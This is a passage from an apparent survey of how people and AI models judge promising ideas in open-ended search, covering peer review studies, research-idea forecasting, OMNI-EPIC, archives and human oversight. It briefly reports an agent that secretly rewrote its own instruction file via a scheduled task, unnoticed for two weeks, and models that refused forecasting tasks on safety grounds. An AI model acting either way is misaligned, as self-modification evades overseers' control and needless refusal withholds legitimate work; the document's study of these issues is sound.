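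The study's main limit is that it defines success as matching the community's choices, including its oversights. If Mathlib contains a valuable theorem that everyone has overlooked, a judge who ranks it at the top loses points because nobody marked it. Gangloff comes closest to addressing this by going back through Mathlib's history. At several past dates, the features put theorems that curators would add to their lists over the next two and a half years at about the 88th percentile of those not yet listed. But most of these additions were already standard results that the curators had not got around to including, so the test provides little evidence of how the features would rank a theorem whose importance nobody had seen.

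### How people and models rate problems

Past choices also do not show why people made them or how much they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues instead asked 63 people with college-level mathematics to rate school contest problems for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. The 18 problems included "What is 28 + 13?" to check that participants were paying attention. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

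Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for 48 to 78 percent of the variation in the human averages. When the human group was split randomly in half, each half's averages accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. These figures are imprecise because there were so few problems, and the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 87 percent.

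Difficulty accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings but at least 90 percent for the reasoning models, which rated problems as interesting more or less to the extent that they found them hard. This difference does not show in the averages. A judge who equates interest with difficulty would undervalue an easy question that opens up a new subject. The reasons the models gave for their interest also matched people's only weakly.

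Most of the models also failed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings for the same problem. It averaged 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, and 12.4 to 21.9 points between people and a single model, depending on the model. Pooling four models reduced the distance to about the human level. This matters for unfamiliar work because it was often researchers from other fields who recognized neglected papers, and a search with one model as its judge would rely on a single set of preferences.

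The researchers also had three models write 90 contest problems and threw out the invalid ones. People found the remaining problems engaging. But contest problems are a familiar genre with thousands of examples to learn from, so this is weak evidence about how people would judge an entirely new kind of question.

### Why definitions are harder to judge

An open-ended search in mathematics needs new definitions as well as new theorems, because definitions determine which questions anyone can ask next. Gangloff's methods largely fail on definitions. People wrote 43,306 of Mathlib's definitions and marked 2,735 of them as main ones. Features known in advance score only 0.609 at ranking the marked definitions, and the model judge scores 0.549, barely better than guessing. Weights learned from theorems do no better, at 0.522. The best predictor is later use, at 0.677, although it added nothing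 for theorems. Gangloff concludes that people value definitions for what they make possible, whereas they value theorems for their content.

The history of entropy, which Gangloff tells in the paper on mathematical creativity, fits this description. Physicists had introduced entropy as a statistical measure of disorder. In the late 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined it for abstract mathematical systems. They wanted to know when two endless random processes, such as repeated rolls of two different dice, are mathematically equivalent. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that processes made of independent draws, like these dice rolls, are equivalent exactly when their entropies are equal. In 2010 Lewis Bowen extended the idea to a much wider class of systems. A referee in 1958 could have seen that the definition was sound and helped with a known problem, but not that it would still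 be leading to new theorems half a century later.

The result on definitions matters for machine discovery because definitions are the artifacts most likely to be stepping stones. If a definition's worth shows mainly in its use, an arbiter who judges new definitions on sight has very little information, however intelligent they are. Still, Gangloff's results do not prove that foresight is impossible. The people who marked the main definitions may have done so when they wrote the files, before most of the later use. If so, they could see something that the features and the model judge did not capture. The score of 0.677 is also modest, so counting later uses leaves much of their judgment unexplained as well.

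Gangloff's proposal to keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use would avoid the need for foresight, but a definition gets used only if someone tries it. In Mathlib, people choose which definitions to build on, so one that looked dull at the start may have had little chance of being found useful. A program could test every new definition by attempting some proofs with it. It would then need a way to tell useful work from busywork, since a program can use its own definitions thousands of times in theorems that nobody wants.

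People could judge a new definition by whether it helps to prove, or shortens the proof of, a theorem they already care about. The October release contains chains of roughly this kind. According to Leech and colleagues, the solution of a famous problem about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results in the release. Anyone who cares about that problem has a reason to keep both, whatever they would have thought of each on its own. A definition that leads only to further machine-made questions would fail this check, even if those questions later turned out to matter.

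## How well experts and AI models pick out promising ideas

Gangloff could check a judge of theorems only against theorems that mathematicians had already singled out. To find out whether judges can spot promising ideas, researchers have to collect ratings early and later compare them with how the ideas turn out. Few studies make that comparison, and many use citations or other people's opinions in place of actual outcomes.

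### Novel grant proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty, randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, and asked them to score each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

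A trained librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in any of the 21 million articles in the PubMed database. With topic, length and the author's record held constant, the most novel proposal was expected to score 2.7 points below the least novel one. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

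That estimate is less reliable than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and they had the author data needed for their controls for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals. Without those controls, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point and could easily be due to chance. The Innovation Growth Lab's summary of a 2012 working paper from the same project reports a more modest effect, in which an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's ranking by 4.5 percentile points.

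Boudreau and colleagues also had no measure of a proposal's true value, which they consider hard to establish even after someone has done the research. They think evaluators misread very novel work by interpreting it through what they already know. But they concede that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be fair.

Their result about expertise is firmer because of the random assignment. Evaluators scored proposals about one point lower when the subject was closest to their own work than when it was farthest from it, probably because specialists notice more flaws. Ranking the proposals by the nearest specialist's score instead of the panel's average moved a proposal by 32 places on average. Outsiders gave higher scores to proposals in general, which doesn't show that they were better at finding the good ones.

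### Papers that journals turned away

Researchers can at least compare judges' opinions with later citations. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews several studies that do this. In one, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Manuscripts that reviewers scored higher later received more citations, so the reviewers could broadly tell strong papers from weak ones. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were eventually cited most, 12 of them without sending them to a reviewer.

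This is only weak evidence that journals are biased against the best work, although people often cite it as proof. The three journals published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, and someone who picked 62 of those 808 at random would miss the entire top 14 about one time in three. The result does suggest that the editors were not especially good at recognizing the very best papers, which is disappointing given how well they did otherwise. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable, since a clinical journal can turn down an excellent biotechnology paper as outside its subject.

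Larger samples confirm that judges are right on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* finds that manuscripts that one journal rejected and another published drew about 40 percent as many citations as the second journal's median paper. Clancy describes Card and DellaVigna's study of economics journals, in which higher reviewer scores predicted more citations even among rejected papers.

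The best evidence that journals have no general prejudice against novel work comes from *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022). Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues analyzed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a manuscript's novelty by how unusual its most unusual pairings of cited journals were, compared with what random citing would produce. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 percent. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors making the final decision favored the most novel fifth by 18 points, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

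Familiarity helped more. Manuscripts with the most conventional typical pairings had a 19.9-point advantage over those with the least conventional. A manuscript can score high on both measures by adding an unusual combination to otherwise standard references, and such manuscripts generally did best.

Teplitskiy and colleagues used the reviewers' own recommendations and later citations as stand-ins for true quality. The recommendations can't reveal a prejudice that all the reviewers share. Rejected manuscripts are also underrepresented, because the researchers needed a published version to measure novelty. At *Cell* they failed to trace 46 percent of the rejected manuscripts but only 5 percent of the accepted ones. If very novel papers are less likely to be traced after a rejection, the sample makes journals seem more open to novelty than they are. The researchers think this is unlikely to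 have seriously distorted their results.

The grant study and the journal study can both be right. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which reviewers are unbiased and like surprising ideas. An idea can surprise them only if they start out doubting it. The same reviewer may therefore turn down a grant proposal, which has no results yet to overcome that doubt, and welcome the finished paper. The model fits the reception of move 37, which commentators came to admire once they saw where it led. It also suggests that an arbiter of machine discoveries should see each artifact with any available test results.

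Both studies define novelty as an unusual combination of familiar things, such as two keywords that every medical researcher knows, so neither covers ideas that the evaluators could not understand.

### AI research ideas before and after testing

Judges can also be too generous. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated those ideas and a language model's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

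In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out. Experts had written 19 of these ideas and the model 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

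| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their final scores are lower than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant on all four measures.

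The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict," and said it would be a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. The second group could see the experimental results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly any of the first reviewers had mentioned. The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments. In six AI projects they used automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters, but leaving those six out does not change the result. They also spent less time on the AI ideas, about 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. That probably matters little, since reviewers rated both sets of projects equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

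Individual ideas' scores before and after were mostly only weakly related. Among the AI ideas, those that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less. A laboratory that chose projects by the early ratings would have funded some weak ideas and passed over better ones.

The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and all concerned prompting language models. The study is therefore better evidence about human judges than about the ideas of current systems. Its final measure was still reviewers' opinions, though these reviewers had seen results.

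### Forecasting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, judged ideas by measured performance instead of opinion. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and tested whether a model could pick which had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, let it search the earlier literature, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than anything GPT-4.1 had seen. It chose correctly 77 percent of the time.

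Twenty-five researchers judged 45 harder pairs, with five researchers on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, about the same as guessing, while the trained model was right on 64.4 percent. Using only the best-performing expert in each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the human figure to just 60 percent. The researchers also tended to favor methods with elaborate mathematics that turned out not to work, a mistake the model largely avoided.

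The model's lead is seven pairs, 29 correct against 22, so its true size is very uncertain. Wen and colleagues report that each expert agreed with the majority of the five 75 percent of the time, and they compare this with the agreement among conference reviewers. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, so the experts shared little judgment that averaging their answers could bring out.

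The model also got 21 of 33 comparisons right on unpublished ideas from the projects that Si and colleagues had people carry out. This is encouraging because the results were unavailable to the model, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning models did little better. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25 percent. Their description of the results as random guessing is therefore a bit harsh. The models had some consistent preferences, but these did little to help them pick winners.

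Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six untrained models on a much wider range of science. Their test, CUSP, turns 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether an advance would happen, by what method, and when. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. When it had to propose a method itself, its proposals were mostly feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what had worked. No model got more than 53 percent of the questions about whether an advance would happen right, and always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. All six models predicted that advances would come later than they did.

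The yes-or-no result probably understates what the models can do. GPT-5.4 was asked whether anyone would show by December 2025 that certain drugs strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning was sensible and had little to do with whether the idea was good. GPT-5.4 also did no better on advances made before its training data ended, even though that data may have covered some of them. This suggests a problem with the questions as well as with the model's ability to predict.

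Volunteers correctly answered 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. Both had the same background documents. However, many of the advances had already happened when the volunteers took part. The researchers told them to skip any they recognized, but half-remembered news may still have helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model when the volunteers took part.

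Experts may also be better than models at recognizing when they cannot tell. In *SciPredict* (2026), some models slightly outscored experts at predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. But the experts were right about 80 percent of the time on questions they considered predictable and about 5 percent of the time on those they thought only an experiment could settle. The models did not reliably distinguish the questions they could answer from those they could not. An arbiter able to make that distinction could send ideas it cannot judge for testing instead of rejecting them.

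Results from the past few months suggest that experience of real outcomes matters more than general ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models lessons drawn from more than 2,600 AI experiments. These lessons improved the models' rankings of untried changes, often by more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results match or beat the leading general ones. Good forecasts also save computing time. *TasteVal* (2026) points out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the budget for experiments whose results are uncertain.

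A model judge can also fail by refusing to answer. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks models to commit to a prediction about a laboratory experiment before they can see the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A search that used either model as its judge would get no verdict on much of its work in these fields.

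### How OMNI and OMNI-EPIC choose what to pursue

Forecasts help when somebody has already decided what counts as success. An open-ended search also requires a way to choose what is worth trying, and for this OMNI and OMNI-EPIC use a language model to estimate what people would find interesting.

OMNI uses two filters to choose which tasks an agent practices. The first tracks how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing. Tasks the agent has mastered and tasks far beyond its ability both show little change, so they get little practice. Many dull tasks pass this filter, because an agent can always get better at tasks like collecting one more log. The second filter uses a language model to identify the dull tasks and cuts their weight to a thousandth. After the agent has practiced for a while, the program runs the language model again to update these labels.

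If the agent had been improving equally fast at all 15 interesting and 90 dull tasks in the Minecraft-like test, the first filter alone would have given the dull tasks 86 percent of the practice. Adding the second filter would have cut their share to about 0.6 percent.

In OMNI, people write the list of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* removes that limit by having language models write new tasks as computer code:

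1. The program takes a small batch of related tasks from its archive.
2. A language model proposes a new task that builds on them, and a model writes the code for a simulated world in which an agent can attempt it.
3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting, which the instructions explain with words such as novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile.
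4. If the answer is yes, an agent trains on the task, and the archive grows. If it is no, the program drops the task.

The model's taste affects both which tasks it proposes and which it approves. The approval step is there because the archive is too long for the model to read at once, so it may propose a task that already exists. Models are also often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

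In OMNI, the agent still occasionally practices a rejected task, so a task that the model underrated has a small chance of proving useful. In OMNI-EPIC, no agent ever attempts a rejected task, so the program collects no evidence that the rejection was a mistake.

### The dilemma of the model judge

Zhang and colleagues set out to emulate the human sense of what is interesting, which is a sensible way to filter out tasks like log collecting. But when the search produces something whose value people would miss, a model that copies human taste will miss it too. A model that departs from human taste might catch it, though people can't confirm this by comparing the model's judgments with their own.

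If a model judge agrees with a panel of experts on 95 out of 100 artifacts, its agreement score is 95 percent whether the model or the panel is wrong about the other five. If engineers train the model until the disagreements disappear, they will have a much faster copy of the panel. That copy is useful when the panel has no time to look at most artifacts, but it doesn't help with artifacts that the panel would look at and reject, because the copy would reject them too.

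In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict which papers would attract more citations, then used it to reward another model for proposing ideas. The first model's predictions remained accurate on papers from later years and in fields it had not trained on. But citations reflect what researchers noticed, and Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their first few years. A model trained on early citations would therefore learn to rate highly novel work lower.

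An AI model that imitates expert judgment can also be less discerning than the experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts' reviews do. A model that judged ideas this way would give novelty too little weight, in addition to any mistakes it copied from the experts.

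*IdeaTaste* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret AI research ideas that differ from what people pursue. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the work that four research communities went on to publish. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, mainly because they found the right general directions but not the specific approaches that people took. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did, even though the later ones might have seen some of the published work. The later models may be worse at choosing ideas, or they may have found good approaches that nobody has tried, which the benchmark doesn't credit.

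Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the judge's ratings with outcomes instead of opinions. Wen and colleagues could say that their model was right where experts were wrong because somebody had run the experiments. To find good ideas that the judge missed, researchers also have to test the ones it rejected. Published papers rarely allow this, since most rejected ideas are never tested.

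In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and a separate program attempted all of them, including those ranked last. The models' first choices were the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would have been. But Kanke found no clear evidence that they did better than simply choosing the experiment the model had written down first.

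Si and colleagues needed 103 hours per idea. At that rate, one person would need more than five years to test 100 rejected ideas by hand. Programs can now do some of this work, so testing a random sample of rejects is becoming practical. Such testing does not remove the dilemma entirely. In Kanke's study, running an experiment established whether it had met its target, but three AI models judged how valuable the result was, and someone would have to check those judgments.

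When an idea's value depends on later uses, even a completed experiment may come too early to reveal it. Researchers could instead test a model's judgment on old papers. They would train the model only on text from before some date, show it papers that everyone was ignoring at the time, and check whether it picked out the few that later proved important. A model trained on no text from after 1994, for example, could be asked about Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity. If it ranked such papers above others that stayed forgotten, it would have shown better judgment than the experts of the day. Today's models can't be used for this test because they were trained on text that reveals which papers became important. The test would also give a model credit only for picking papers that people came to value, and not for noticing something that everyone still overlooks.

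## Whether human judgment stops the search at the human limit

A model judge that copies human taste also copies its blind spots, so giving such a model the job does not remove the worry about a ceiling. Written out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. The program builds only on artifacts that the arbiter keeps.
2. The arbiter keeps only artifacts whose worth they can see.
3. Nobody can see the worth of an artifact without understanding it.
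4. Nobody can understand some superhuman discoveries in the time available.

If all four premises are true, the program never builds on those discoveries. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The argument that human judgment stops the search applies only to discoveries that people cannot understand even when they see them. A discovery can also be superhuman because people would never have thought of it. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a method for finding research directions that people are unlikely to think of. One model estimates whether a direction makes sense, another estimates how likely existing researchers are to propose it, and the program looks for directions that make sense but that nobody is likely to propose. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that scientists can evaluate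 such an idea once somebody has formulated it. Move 37 and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture were both of this kind. A search with a human arbiter can therefore go far beyond what people would have found alone.

### Keeping what the arbiter rejects

A program's designers decide whether it builds only on what the arbiter keeps. They can have it archive rejected artifacts and return to them later.

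Novelty search relies on an archive and needs no arbiter. The programmer first chooses a way to describe behavior, such as where a robot ends up. The archive starts out empty, and the program adds a behavior whenever its novelty score exceeds a threshold, as *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) explains. *Agent Spaces* (2021) gives the score that Lehman and Stanley used, which is the average squared distance from the new behavior b to its k nearest neighbors in the archive:

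N(b) = (1/k) Σ d(b, a)², summed over the k nearest archived behaviors a.

Suppose k is 3 and the archive holds robots that stopped 1, 2 and 3 meters down a corridor. A robot that stops at 6 meters scores (25 + 16 + 9) / 3, or about 16.7, while one that stops at 2.5 meters scores about 0.9. With a threshold of 5, the program stores only the robot that went 6 meters. Nobody has to decide whether going far is good, but human judgment still matters because people choose how robots are described. Here the description records only where a robot stops, so if one robot walks to a spot and another rolls there, both get the same description and the program discards the later one, however original its movement.

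Quality-diversity algorithms combine variety with a measure of success. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known one, MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviors into cells and keeps the best artifact found in each. *DEI* (2026) applies it to small programs that fight one another inside a computer's memory. One axis of the grid combines a program's length with how long it survives, and the other is the share of memory it touches. A new program enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. A mediocre program with an unusual style can stay in the archive because it competes only with programs like itself. But the algorithm discards a program that scores below its cell's occupant, even if that program could have led to something better.

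In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept an archive of coding agents, which are AI programs that edit software. In each round, an agent from the archive rewrote part of its own code, and the system stored the new version if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to be chosen as parents, but every agent had some chance. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a standard set of software problems, compared with 20 percent for the original. Two versions in its line of descent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a judge who approved only improvements would have ended that line in round 4.

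These dips may be partly chance, since a score based on 60 tasks is typically off by about six percentage points. That does not weaken the case for an archive, because an arbiter would have had only the same noisy scores to judge by. The researchers also ran a version without an archive, which did worse. But that version always modified its latest agent, however bad, so the comparison does not show that an archive beats keeping only the best agent found so far.

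*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent's potential by how well its descendants perform. This postpones the judgment until there are results to base it on, but the system has to let an agent have descendants first. People still supply the test that the descendants take.

An archive also lets a program reuse an artifact for a new purpose. Hughes and colleagues describe POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them, and occasionally moves an agent to a different course. Some agents eventually master courses that no agent could learn through direct training.

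Storage is cheap, but an archived artifact contributes nothing until the program returns to it. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, warn that when there are many possible behaviors, novelty search can spend most of its effort in areas that will never yield anything promising. Suppose a system archives 10,000 artifacts a day and picks 1,000 a day at random to build on. After a year, the archive holds 3.65 million artifacts, and each has about one chance in 3,650 of being picked on a given day. At that rate, the average wait is about ten years, and it gets longer as the archive grows. To do better than chance, someone or something has to choose which artifacts to build on, and the chooser's blind spots then matter again. Archiving therefore prevents permanent loss, but an artifact may still go unused for a very long time.

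### Seeing worth without understanding

People can often see that something is valuable without understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) recall in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and that they still prescribe lithium without one. Mathematicians valued the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody could yet follow it, because it answered a question they had already asked.

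In each of these cases, people already knew what result they wanted. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish between a slow test and one that does not exist. A drug may need years of trials, but everyone knows what would count as success. For a new concept, the tasks that would show its value may not exist yet, and people may not be able to state them without the concept. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap.

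Their criterion for a useful new concept shows where the difficulty comes from. Let L(π) be the length of the concept's definition. For each task f in a family of tasks, let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution that a limited search can find without the concept, and L′(f) the length with it. The concept pays for itself if:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summed over all tasks in the family.

Cao and Yang also require the concept to make some previously unachievable tasks achievable. Suppose a definition takes up 50 lines and shortens every proof that uses it by 10. If three proofs use it, it saves only 30 lines, fewer than it adds, so a judge would reject it. If ten proofs use it, it saves 100. A judge who rejected the definition when only three of the proofs existed would have calculated correctly, but the answer changed because people later wrote seven more.

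Cao and Yang conclude that open-ended AI needs to revise its own standards of success as its concepts grow. In July 2026 they found no general system that clearly did this. The argument about human judgment applies to programs that choose their own aims, but hardly to FunSearch and similar programs, which work with a vocabulary and a test that people supply. If a program that chose its own aims also revised its own standards, it would no longer depend on what people can recognize as valuable. But it might also come to rate worthless artifacts highly, and people who could not understand the artifacts would have trouble noticing.

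### Never understood, or not understood in time

People may fail to understand a discovery in time because they could never understand it, or because they need more time than the search allows. These two possibilities have very different consequences, and the evidence for them also differs.

No one has established a case of a discovery that people could never understand. Pierucci and colleagues argue that AI models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of their argument is that people could in principle put all finite descriptions into a numbered list, but not all the ways of sorting an infinite set of internal states into two groups, so most of those ways have no description. This has little bearing on real models, because any distinction that a running program makes has at least one finite description, the program itself. The practical question is whether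 people can find a description short and familiar enough to think with. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models contain distinctions that lack an adequate human concept.

They also note that researchers could find a pattern inside a model, change it, and measure the effect on the model's behavior without knowing what the pattern represents. An arbiter could likewise judge an artifact by its measurable effects and learn that it does something useful, even if no one could ever explain it.

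A community can also understand more than any of its members. Heidari and Mohseni consider a result understood if different people grasp different parts of it and the community as a whole can check and challenge it. Because no one person has to understand the whole artifact, the limit is much higher than the example of the forgetful encyclopedia reader suggests.

What people can understand depends heavily on what they already know. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) describes researchers who trained a small neural network to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. When they examined the network, they found that it had learned to convert addition into rotation around a circle, using a branch of mathematics called Fourier analysis. They could work this out because they knew Fourier analysis, without which they would have seen only a mass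 of numbers.

Teaching can therefore move the limit, as it did for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. Sometimes explanation comes quickly. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that its model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances, nine mathematicians, who had presumably seen the proof in advance, published a paper the same day verifying the argument and putting it into ordinary mathematical language. Park stresses that experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could build on it.

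The human limit can also fall. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well afterwards and did not save a significant amount of time. If universities train fewer experts, or train them less well, people will need longer to understand each discovery.

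When people take a long time to understand discoveries, the search slows down but does not have to stop, as long as the human arbiter can postpone judgment. Suppose a program needs an hour to produce each new step and people need a month to understand it. Ten steps would take ten hours without an arbiter and about ten months with one who waits for an explanation each time. If the arbiter discards whatever nobody has understood by the end of the day, the search stops at the first step.

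### How lines die out before the limit

People probably recognize the value of fewer artifacts as the artifacts become stranger. The four premises instead suggest a sharp boundary, with the arbiter keeping everything on one side and discarding everything on the other. If recognition declines gradually, the arbiter can discard most of the valuable discoveries long before reaching any that nobody could understand.

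Suppose a valuable discovery comes at the end of a line of ten artifacts, each built on the one before, and the arbiter recognizes the value of each with probability p, independently of the others. The whole line then survives with probability p¹⁰. If the program archives half of the rejected artifacts and later builds on them, each step survives with probability p + (1 − p)/2.

| Chance of recognizing each step | Lines that survive all ten steps | Lines that survive if half the rejected steps are archived and reused |
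|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Even an arbiter who recognizes nine steps out of ten loses about two lines in three. When the arbiter recognizes only half the steps, more than 50 times as many lines survive with the archive as without it, but most are still lost.

The chance of recognition could also fall along the line. Suppose it starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.1 with each step, reaching 0.05 at the tenth. The arbiter still recognizes 65 percent of the artifacts that reach the fourth step, but only 39 percent of lines get past it. Fewer than one line in 10,000 reaches the end. People watching this search would see no clear limit and might conclude that the program had run out of good ideas.

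The assumption of independence is unrealistic because the same arbiter judges every step with the same tastes. Suppose the arbiter recognizes 90 percent of the steps in half of all lines and 10 percent in the other half. The average is still 50 percent, but about 17 percent of lines now survive instead of 0.1 percent, and almost all of them come from the half that suits the arbiter's taste. When blind spots are concentrated like this, more lines survive overall than the table shows, but some kinds of discovery are lost almost completely. A second arbiter with different tastes would help a great deal.

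A discovery may also be reachable by several routes, as when three botanists arrived at Mendel's ratios. If 100 independent lines of ten steps lead to the same discovery and the arbiter recognizes half of all steps, the chance that at least one line survives is about 9 percent without the archive and more than 99 percent with it.

Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real open-ended search. Stepping stones often fail to improve the score and may even lower it, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes, so they are probably harder to recognize than finished discoveries. But Ecoffet and colleagues report that human selection made novelty search more efficient in early experiments, so an arbiter can also help a search.

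Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into separate copies, and seeing how far the copies diverge. Researchers could adapt this experiment to measure the losses from the arbiter's rejections. One copy would build only on what the arbiter accepted, while another would also build on a random sample of what the arbiter rejected. Researchers could then count how many valuable artifacts descended from the rejects.

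### Stopping as a safeguard

An arbiter who halts a search when nobody can follow it may be doing what the search's designers intended. Hughes and colleagues argue that as artifacts become more complex, people lose the ability to give informed oversight and guidance. A system that has reached this point may be unsafe, and by their definition it is no longer open-ended for its human observers, because they have stopped learning from it. They argue against building such a system. They think an open-ended system should instead help its observers keep up, for example by having the goal of teaching them, and should alert them to unexpected artifacts that may be important.

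Sheth and colleagues add that an observer may correctly judge an artifact to be safe and still have no basis for judging later ones, which will be less predictable. They describe a reported case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, software for autonomous AI agents, scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the file governing its own behavior. People noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. A system that makes 10,000 artifacts a day would produce 140,000 in that time, all possibly shaped by the altered instructions.

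As a safeguard, Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much more complex or novel each artifact can be than the last, so that people can keep up. They argue that an open-ended system cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety all at once, and that improving two of them must worsen the third. This is plausible if the available tools stay the same, but they do not prove it. Better methods of explaining artifacts could make a search safer without slowing it down.

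Ecoffet and colleagues explain that an open-ended search is hard to control by other means because the designer sets only the incentives and the environment, much like someone regulating an economy, instead of specifying a product. They note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia devastated the local ecology without affecting the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders chose which foxes reproduced in each generation, while nobody had such control over the toads after their release. This difference favors having an arbiter in the loop. But a breeder can easily see whether a fox is tame, and an arbiter may have no comparable way to recognize a dangerous artifact.

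Ecoffet and colleagues also argue for creativity over control. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who care about justice, art and ideas, and who often pursue them instead of having more children. If someone had eliminated everything that did not serve reproduction, much of what people now value would never have appeared. A designer who restricts an open-ended search to today's aims could lose something similar. But evolution also produced parasites and predators, and nobody was responsible for the results.

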